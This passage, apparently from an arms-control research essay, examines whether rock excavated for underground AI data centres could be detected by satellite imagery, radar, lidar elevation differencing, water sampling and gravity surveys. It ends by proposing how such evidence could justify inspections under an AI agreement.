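Pickaxe Mountain should not count among the 15, because Iran announced the project and analysts looked for the tunnels near a nuclear complex they were already watching. The heaps helped them follow the work afterwards. Behjatabad is a better example of a site discovered from images, but Lair does not explain what the Twitter user noticed first. It could have been the new roads or the entrances.

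Plant 816 is useful evidence because China chose to reveal it, so its inclusion does not depend on anyone having noticed the spoil. A collection of such cases would be a fairer test of whether spoil reveals secret sites. Researchers could check old images of each site for heaps, and intelligence records for signs that analysts had understood them. The collection would still be biased, because governments are more likely to open plants they have abandoned than ones they still use, and many intelligence records remain secret.

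Even a fair sample from the 1960s and 1970s would be a poor guide to the chances of detection today. The builders of Plant 816 faced only occasional photographs on film, while builders now face daily commercial images, radar that works through mist, and amateurs who search the results as a hobby. The chances also depend on local conditions. Fresh rock stands out in the Iranian desert, but in wet country such as Fuling, vegetation could soon cover it, as Snowy Hydro hopes will happen to its reshaped rock heaps in Australia.

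An inspectorate could measure its performance with a blind test. Its managers would choose a region where builders had recently dug several tunnels and give analysts images of it without the tunnels' locations. They would then record how many tunnels the analysts found, how long each took to find and how many ordinary quarries the analysts mistook for tunnel sites. Repeating the test in deserts, forests and busy mining districts would show where spoil is most useful for finding tunnels. The results would still overstate how well the analysts could find secret sites, because the builders of the test tunnels had no reason to hide their rock.

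## What each disposal method leaves behind and who could see it

The traces an inspector can find depend on how the builder disposed of the rock and how long ago the work ended. The table compares the six methods. Its third column is partly a forecast, because the deposits at the Brenner and Snowy 2.0 are too new to show how well plants will cover them.

| Method | Trace during the work | Trace after ten years | Means of observing it | Innocent activities that look the same |
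|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil heap | Bare rock, haul roads, rising ground | A new hill, perhaps under plants; altered drainage water | Optical images, then height maps and water samples | Mine waste, quarry stockpiles, landscaping |
| Valley fill | Diverted stream, trucks or conveyors, rising floor | Flatter, higher floor with an engineered stream | Height maps, water samples, boreholes | Coal mining, road building, landfill |
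| Placement in water | Barges or shore trucks, booms, cloudy water | Islands or shallows, or only a changed bed | Optical images and ship tracking, then sonar and cores | Harbour works, dredging, land reclamation |
| Old pit | Trucks or a conveyor running into the pit, dust | A shallower hole, or none | Height maps made before and after | Landfill, restoration of closed mines |
| Dispersal | Regular trains, ships or lorries; many patches of bare ground | Many small or thin fills | Transport and waste records, drivers, detailed height maps | House building, farm improvement, flood banks |
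| Aggregate | Crushers, stockpiles, sludge | Rock inside concrete and embankments | Images of the plant, records of sales and cement | Quarrying, ordinary concrete works |

With almost every method, bare rock or machinery is visible to satellites while the work is under way. Ten years later, heaps, valley fills and filled pits can still be measured as changes in ground height. If builders scattered or sold the rock, inspectors would depend mainly on records and on people who took part. The last column matters at every stage because all of these activities are far more common than secret tunnelling.

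### Satellite images and radar

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels are small enough to show a heap of bare rock but too large to identify a truck. Commercial images resolve details of about 30 cm, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for verifying nuclear arms limits by satellite. The paper adds that a picture Donald Trump published in 2019 revealed that American spy satellites can resolve 10 cm.

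| Means | Smallest detail | Time between passes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 optical | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites | Anyone, free |
| Planet Labs optical | 3 m | 1 day | Paying customers |
| Detailed commercial optical | 30 cm | Irregular, often to order | Paying customers |
| Sentinel-1 radar | About 5 by 20 m | 12 days with one satellite, 6 with two | Anyone, free |
| Lidar (laser measurement from aircraft) | About 1 m | Often years | Whoever may fly over the site |

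The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests optical images on above-ground data centres. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024, the day before the developer announced the project, shows the outline of a new site and a dark line of disturbed ground. But this image was found once the location was known, and the paper describes such images as better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch.

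Cost is one obstacle to a wider search. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the same study, so a single set covering a country of 500,000 square kilometres would cost at least $7.5 million. Inspectors could search the free images first and buy detailed ones only for places that looked suspicious.

A vegetation index helps automate that first search. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, while bare rock reflects both about equally. The most common index is (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red). If leaves reflect 45 per cent of the near-infrared and 5 per cent of the red, the index is 0.8. For rock that reflects 30 and 25 per cent, it is 0.09. Software can pick out places where the index suddenly falls and stays low. Harvesting a field also lowers the index, but it usually recovers the next season.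 In a desert, the index hardly changes when rock is dumped, because few plants grow there.

Satellite radar can detect disturbed ground even where it looks unchanged. The satellite records the brightness of the returning signal, which CSIS used at Pickaxe Mountain, and also its phase, the point in its cycle at which each wave arrives. If the ground is undisturbed, the phase pattern is nearly the same on the next pass, but dumping rock or heavy traffic scrambles it. Morić and Korda suggest using radar to detect traffic around nuclear weapons stores. Rain, ploughing and wind in the trees also scramble the pattern, so the method works best on dry, open ground.

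The phase can also reveal whether a fill is settling. Sentinel-1's radar has a wavelength of about 5.6 cm. When the ground sinks 2.8 cm away from the satellite, the signal travels one extra wavelength there and back, so its phase shifts by one full cycle. A fill 10 m deep that settled by half a per cent would sink 5 cm, or almost two cycles. If it sank more than 1.4 cm between passes, the reading would be ambiguous, so very fresh fill is difficult to measure. Later, the moving leaves of dense vegetation disturb the phase. Even a clear result would show only that the ground was sinking, which also happens at landfills, drained farmland and old mines.

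### The thinnest layer that height maps can reveal

Elevation differencing means subtracting an older height map from a newer one, point by point. A positive result may mean that somebody added material there, or that one of the maps is wrong.

*An Inventory of Topographic Surface Changes* (Gesch, 2014) applied the method to the United States except Alaska and Hawaii. Gesch, of the US Geological Survey (USGS), took the heights that a radar on the Space Shuttle measured in February 2000 and subtracted the heights on old maps. Both data sets had pixels about 30 m across. Compared with accurately surveyed points, the map heights were typically off by 2.44 m and the radar heights by 3.91 m.

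The smallest change that counts as real is then

*T* = 3 × √(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the typical errors of the two surveys. Squaring and adding them gives the typical error of the difference, and the factor of three leaves less than a 1 per cent chance that error alone explains the result. With Gesch's figures, *T* is 13.8 m. USGS's *Significant Change Thresholds* gives 12.87 m overall, perhaps because it uses slightly different error estimates. The threshold falls to about 10 m on farmland and rises to 17.57 m in evergreen forest, where the radar reflected from within the trees instead of from the ground.

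Lidar is far more accurate. AmeriGEOSS's *Vertical Land Change, Perry County, Kentucky* quotes the specification for a lidar survey in a coal-mining county, which allowed a typical height error of at most 15 cm. The table applies Gesch's formula to four pairs of surveys. The last two columns give the largest area over which fill could be spread evenly and still be thick enough to reach the threshold.

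| Older survey | Newer survey | Thinnest detectable layer | Hidden hall, 65,000 m³ of fill | Example cavern, 1.3 million m³ of fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old maps | Shuttle radar | 13.8 m | 0.5 ha | 9 ha |
| Shuttle radar | Lidar | 11.7 m | 0.6 ha | 11 ha |
| Old maps | Lidar | 7.3 m | 0.9 ha | 18 ha |
| Lidar | Lidar | 0.64 m | 10 ha | 204 ha |

The Shuttle's height measurements cover most of the inhabited world, but if they are the only baseline, the threshold would be almost 12 m even if the new survey were perfect. A verification body would therefore gain a great deal from accurate surveys made before an agreement begins.

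The Padaster valley fill described earlier has a mean depth of 34 m, which exceeds every threshold in the table. The heaps at Snowy 2.0 average just over 14 m, slightly above the threshold for open ground but below the one for forest. The clay on Wallasea Island averages 0.9 m deep, so only a pair of lidar surveys could detect it.

These thresholds apply to single points. Averaging thousands of points can reveal a thinner layer, because random errors partly cancel. An error shared by a whole survey does not cancel, but analysts can estimate it from nearby roads or bare rock that should not have moved. A remaining error of 10 cm across the example cavern's 13 hectares of fill would change the measured volume by 13,000 cubic metres, equivalent to about 10,000 cubic metres of rock before excavation. Uncertainty about how tightly the fill is packed has a far larger effect on the estimate of excavated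 volume.

Searching a whole country also produces many false detections. The area Gesch studied contains about 8.5 billion pixels. If errors followed a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of those pixels, or 23 million, would pass the threshold by chance. USGS therefore grouped neighbouring pixels and filtered the groups. USGS's *Filtering of Elevation Difference Mask to Identify True Topographic Changes* lists volume, land cover and distance from known mines among the characteristics recorded for each group. An inspector would have to be careful when filtering by distance from mines, because a real fill far from any known mine would be among the most interesting finds.

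After filtering, 5,263 areas remained. The smallest covered 3 hectares, according to USGS's *Results Information*. At the overall threshold of 12.87 m, a fill of that area contains 386,000 cubic metres, or about 300,000 cubic metres of rock before excavation. The inventory would have missed the hidden hall's fill even if all of it had been in one place. *Significant Topographic Changes in the United States* explains that USGS chose to miss some real changes to report fewer false ones. A treaty inspectorate might make the opposite choice, but would then need enough staff to examine many more false alarms.

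### Forty years of valley fills in Appalachia

Coal mining in the Appalachians provides better evidence of how long deposits last than any of the tunnels. Miners there blast away ridges to reach the coal and tip the waste rock into nearby valleys. Ross, McGlynn and Bernhardt (2016) estimated in *Deep Impact* that this had put more than 6.4 cubic kilometres of broken rock into 1,544 valley fills in southern West Virginia. The average fill holds about 4.1 million cubic metres, three times the volume of the fill from the example cavern.

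The researchers compared maps made before mining became widespread with heights measured from aircraft in 2010. Duke University's *Central Appalachia Flatter Due to Mountaintop Mining* (2016) reports that the mines and fills were 10 to 200 m deep. The median slope of the mined land had fallen by nearly 10 degrees, and its average height had risen by 3 m even though miners had removed coal, presumably because rock takes up more space once broken. Ross told the university that the changes in landform might last thousands of years.

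*Mapping the yearly extent of surface coal mining in Central Appalachia* reports that native forest generally fails to return to mined land, and that grass and shrubs grow there instead. An analyst could therefore notice an old fill as an unusual clearing in the forest, although farms and pasture also make clearings. This may not hold everywhere, since builders who spread good soil and tend young trees could restore more of the forest.

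The water changes because it has more contact with minerals. Before mining, it moved through 0.5 to 2 m of soil, but afterwards it may pass through 100 m of broken rock in the fill. Ross and colleagues had monitoring data for 91 of the fills, about 6 per cent of the total. Acidity and selenium levels in the streams below tended to vary with the amount of rock in the fill. Duke University reports that effects on water quality can last at least 30 years.

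Alkaline water can be especially informative where the natural soil is acidic. In the Twentymile Creek area of West Virginia, surveys found no carbonate minerals in the upper 2 m of forest soil, although deeper rocks contain them. Alkaline water there may therefore have passed through rock brought up from well below the surface. *Mountaintop removal coal mining impacts on structural and functional indicators* compares five streams below mines there with five in forested valleys. An inspector could also compare several streams of each kind, because a single stream might be unusual for natural reasons.

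An inspector can first check the water with a simple meter. It measures specific conductance, the water's ability to carry an electric current, which rises with dissolved salt. Armstead, Bitzer-Creathers and Wilson (2016), in *The Effects of Elevated Specific Conductivity on the Chronic Toxicity*, describe how alkaline discharges from mountaintop mines raise conductance and have been implicated in declines of stream invertebrates, which include insects and other small animals. McMillan, Schoenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Macroinvertebrate communities respond to spatial patterns of water quality and habitat*, link invertebrate communities to conditions at different points along the streams. These animals could thus give an inspector another reason to test the water, though road salt, sewage and poor habitat can also affect them.

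The evidence about landforms applies to tunnel spoil more directly than the evidence about water, because coal-bearing rocks often contain selenium and sulphides, whereas clean granite may release much less. The hidden hall's fill would also be less than 2 per cent the size of an average Appalachian fill, so a stream of the same size would dilute its drainage much more. Inspectors who were denied access could sample the water only if it flowed into a neighbouring country before larger rivers diluted it.

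### Tracking ships and checking permits

Outsiders can follow some shipments of rock without the builder's help, because large commercial ships broadcast their identity and position. Teague and colleagues describe how analysts combine these signals with radar images to find ships that have switched off or altered their transmitters. Governments already use this technique to enforce sanctions. It could help trace sea-going ships like those that supplied Wallasea, but would be less useful for small barges on a lake.

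Permits can also make ordinary images useful as evidence. The Federation of American Scientists describes a dispute over xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines but aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. Observers could check the number of turbines against the permit without entering the building or knowing what its computers were doing. They could check a declared volume of spoil in the same way, although measuring a volume of rock is harder than counting turbines.

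### What AI verification proposals include

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements give little attention to excavated rock. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. Only one of the eight, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, lists geophysical detection of underground construction. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use several such methods, but their entry does not mention excavated rock.

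Gravity measurement is one geophysical method that might detect a hidden hall. Excavating the example hall removes 135,000 tonnes of rock. If the hall's centre were 100 m below a gravity meter, the missing mass would reduce gravity there by about 90 parts per billion. A good field instrument can detect a few parts per billion, but the effect falls with the square of the distance, to about 10 parts per billion at 300 m. Surveyors would have to stand above the hall and correct for the shape of the mountain. Natural caves and old mines would also reduce the reading, so the method is better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a country.

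In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplementary method that works best alongside inspections of suspect sites. They expect underground construction to cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open, which gives whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies more chances to learn about it. Moving the spoil requires still more people. Their discussion of images and inspections doesn't consider what the rock itself could show.

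Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of satellite detection on cooling equipment. They consider most sites with at least 10,000 H100s detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They are much less sure about hidden sites and say active concealment has been studied too little. They do not analyse geophysical methods in detail. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites more likely than underwater ones, mainly because technicians could reach the hardware. They also do not discuss spoil.

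Koopmanschap and Barten put the footprint of a building for 10,000 H100s at about 2,000 square metres, which makes a rough spoil estimate possible. The table is based on the assumption that underground halls would need the same floor area and be 10 m high.

| Site | Hall floor | Rock in the ground | 27-tonne truckloads | Placed fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 1,000 m² | 10,000 m³ | 1,000 | 13,000 m³ |
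| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 m² | 20,000 m³ | 2,000 | 26,000 m³ |
| 100,000 H100s | 20,000 m² | 200,000 m³ | 20,000 | 260,000 m³ |

These estimates are low, because access tunnels and rooms for power and cooling equipment could easily double them. Even so, the example cavern of one million bank cubic metres looks much larger than a data centre would need. The hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres could hold 10,000 H100s with room left over. The USGS inventory would probably have missed the fill from halls for 100,000 H100s, unless tunnels and equipment rooms added a lot of rock.

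With newer chips, the same computing power will require less excavation. According to Scher and Thiergart, computing power per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If power and cooling determine the size of a hall, the same hall could hold about four times as much computing power after three years. An inspectorate would therefore have to treat smaller digs as suspicious as chips improve.

Distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across distant sites, makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart consider a group of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, where excavating the halls at each site would produce only about 1,000 truckloads of rock. They expect tracking chips from the factory to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Searching is still useful because chips made before tracking began may already be missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten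 estimate that about a million of these chips are hard to account for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

### Searching old images

The best argument for examining spoil is that inspectors can look for it after construction ends. Teague and colleagues point out that satellites will miss the construction of an underwater site if it ends before monitoring begins. On land, archived images can reduce this problem. American Landsat satellites have photographed the ground since 1972, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that old commercial images are easier to obtain than new ones. If an agreement began in 2027, its inspectors could still search archived images for heaps that appeared in 2020 and were later covered by grass.

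Spoil also appears early, since digging may begin years before anyone installs a chip. Power use and waste heat can reveal a data centre only when its computers are running. An early warning would give diplomats time to ask questions before the site could break any limit on AI training.

The strongest objection is that legitimate excavation is extremely common. Fills made up 32.5 per cent of the changes in Gesch's inventory, or about 1,710 places, counting only large ones. Mining was the main cause of change, but road building, urban development, dams and landfills also contributed. The part of West Virginia that Ross and colleagues studied had one valley fill for every 7.4 square kilometres. The fill from an undeclared cavern would have been smaller than the average valley fill there.

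These legitimate digs would cause false alarms in a search. Suppose a country has 1,700 new fills from legitimate work and one from an undeclared data centre. Permits and mine records explain 95 per cent of the legitimate fills, leaving 85. Analysts then look near each remaining fill for tunnel entrances, heavy power lines and cooling equipment. If this check has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the real site and a 5 per cent chance of flagging each legitimate one, it will flag about four legitimate sites on average. A flagged site then has roughly a one in six chance of being the data centre. These rates are invented, but they show why a heap of rock and a power line could justify questions without supporting an accusation.

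Someone who finds an excavation may still not know its purpose. Morić and Korda calculate that digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, which made a noticeable pile. In 2021, independent analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Silos are easier to recognise because they have a fairly standard design and require specialised equipment. The hidden hall would produce as much material as 45 Minuteman silos, but that would not make its purpose easier to identify, because a tunnel entrance could lead to computers, ammunition or a railway.

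A search that finds no suspicious spoil is some evidence against a large new excavation, but very weak evidence against the use of existing caverns like those at Lefdal.

### How a heap could justify an inspection

A good case for an inspection would start with the smallest excavation that could have produced the fill. Suppose a state declares a tunnel of 300,000 bank cubic metres, and two lidar surveys show 650,000 cubic metres of new compacted granite fill. At the highest placed-to-bank ratio in the earlier table, 1.43, the fill came from at least 455,000 bank cubic metres of rock, which is 155,000 more than the declared tunnel would produce. Using the floor area figure above, the extra space could hold more than 70,000 H100s, before allowing for access tunnels and equipment.

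Choosing the highest ratio gives the state the benefit of the doubt. Inspectors would still have to consider whether some of the fill came from quarries, road cuttings or another declared project. They should also check whether the fill was compacted. If it was loose, with a swell factor of 1.7, the same 650,000 cubic metres would come from about 382,000 in the ground, and the surplus would fall to 82,000.

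Inspectors could first ask the state for documents, such as tunnel drawings, truck or conveyor records, and permits for the places that received the rock. If these explained the surplus, inspectors could close the case without entering a sensitive site. Otherwise, they could ask to take cores from the fill and survey the tunnels it supposedly came from. They would visit the halls only if the surplus was still unexplained. Each step would reveal more to the inspectors and require stronger grounds than the one before.

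The state's response would also be evidence. Morić and Korda argue that refusing to cooperate or explain is a better indicator of non-compliance than most routine inspection findings. But a refusal would not prove that the site contained AI chips, because states have other military secrets to protect. A rule requiring states to explain large digs would make refusal a violation. The agreement should also limit what inspectors may look at, or rivals could use rock piles as an excuse to visit unrelated military sites.

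Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already include a suitable tool, the challenge inspection, which lets one party demand a visit to check a specific concern. Koopmanschap and Barten class these inspections as checks on facilities already under control, so an agreement would have to state that the right extends to suspected sites.

Inspectors could monitor declared underground works as they are built instead of waiting for a suspicious heap. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a facility's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Regular surveys of the tunnels and the spoil would let inspectors compare the two before concrete covered the walls and buyers took the rock away. If there were more spoil than the recorded tunnels should have produced, inspectors would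 know which month and section of tunnel to check for an unrecorded opening.
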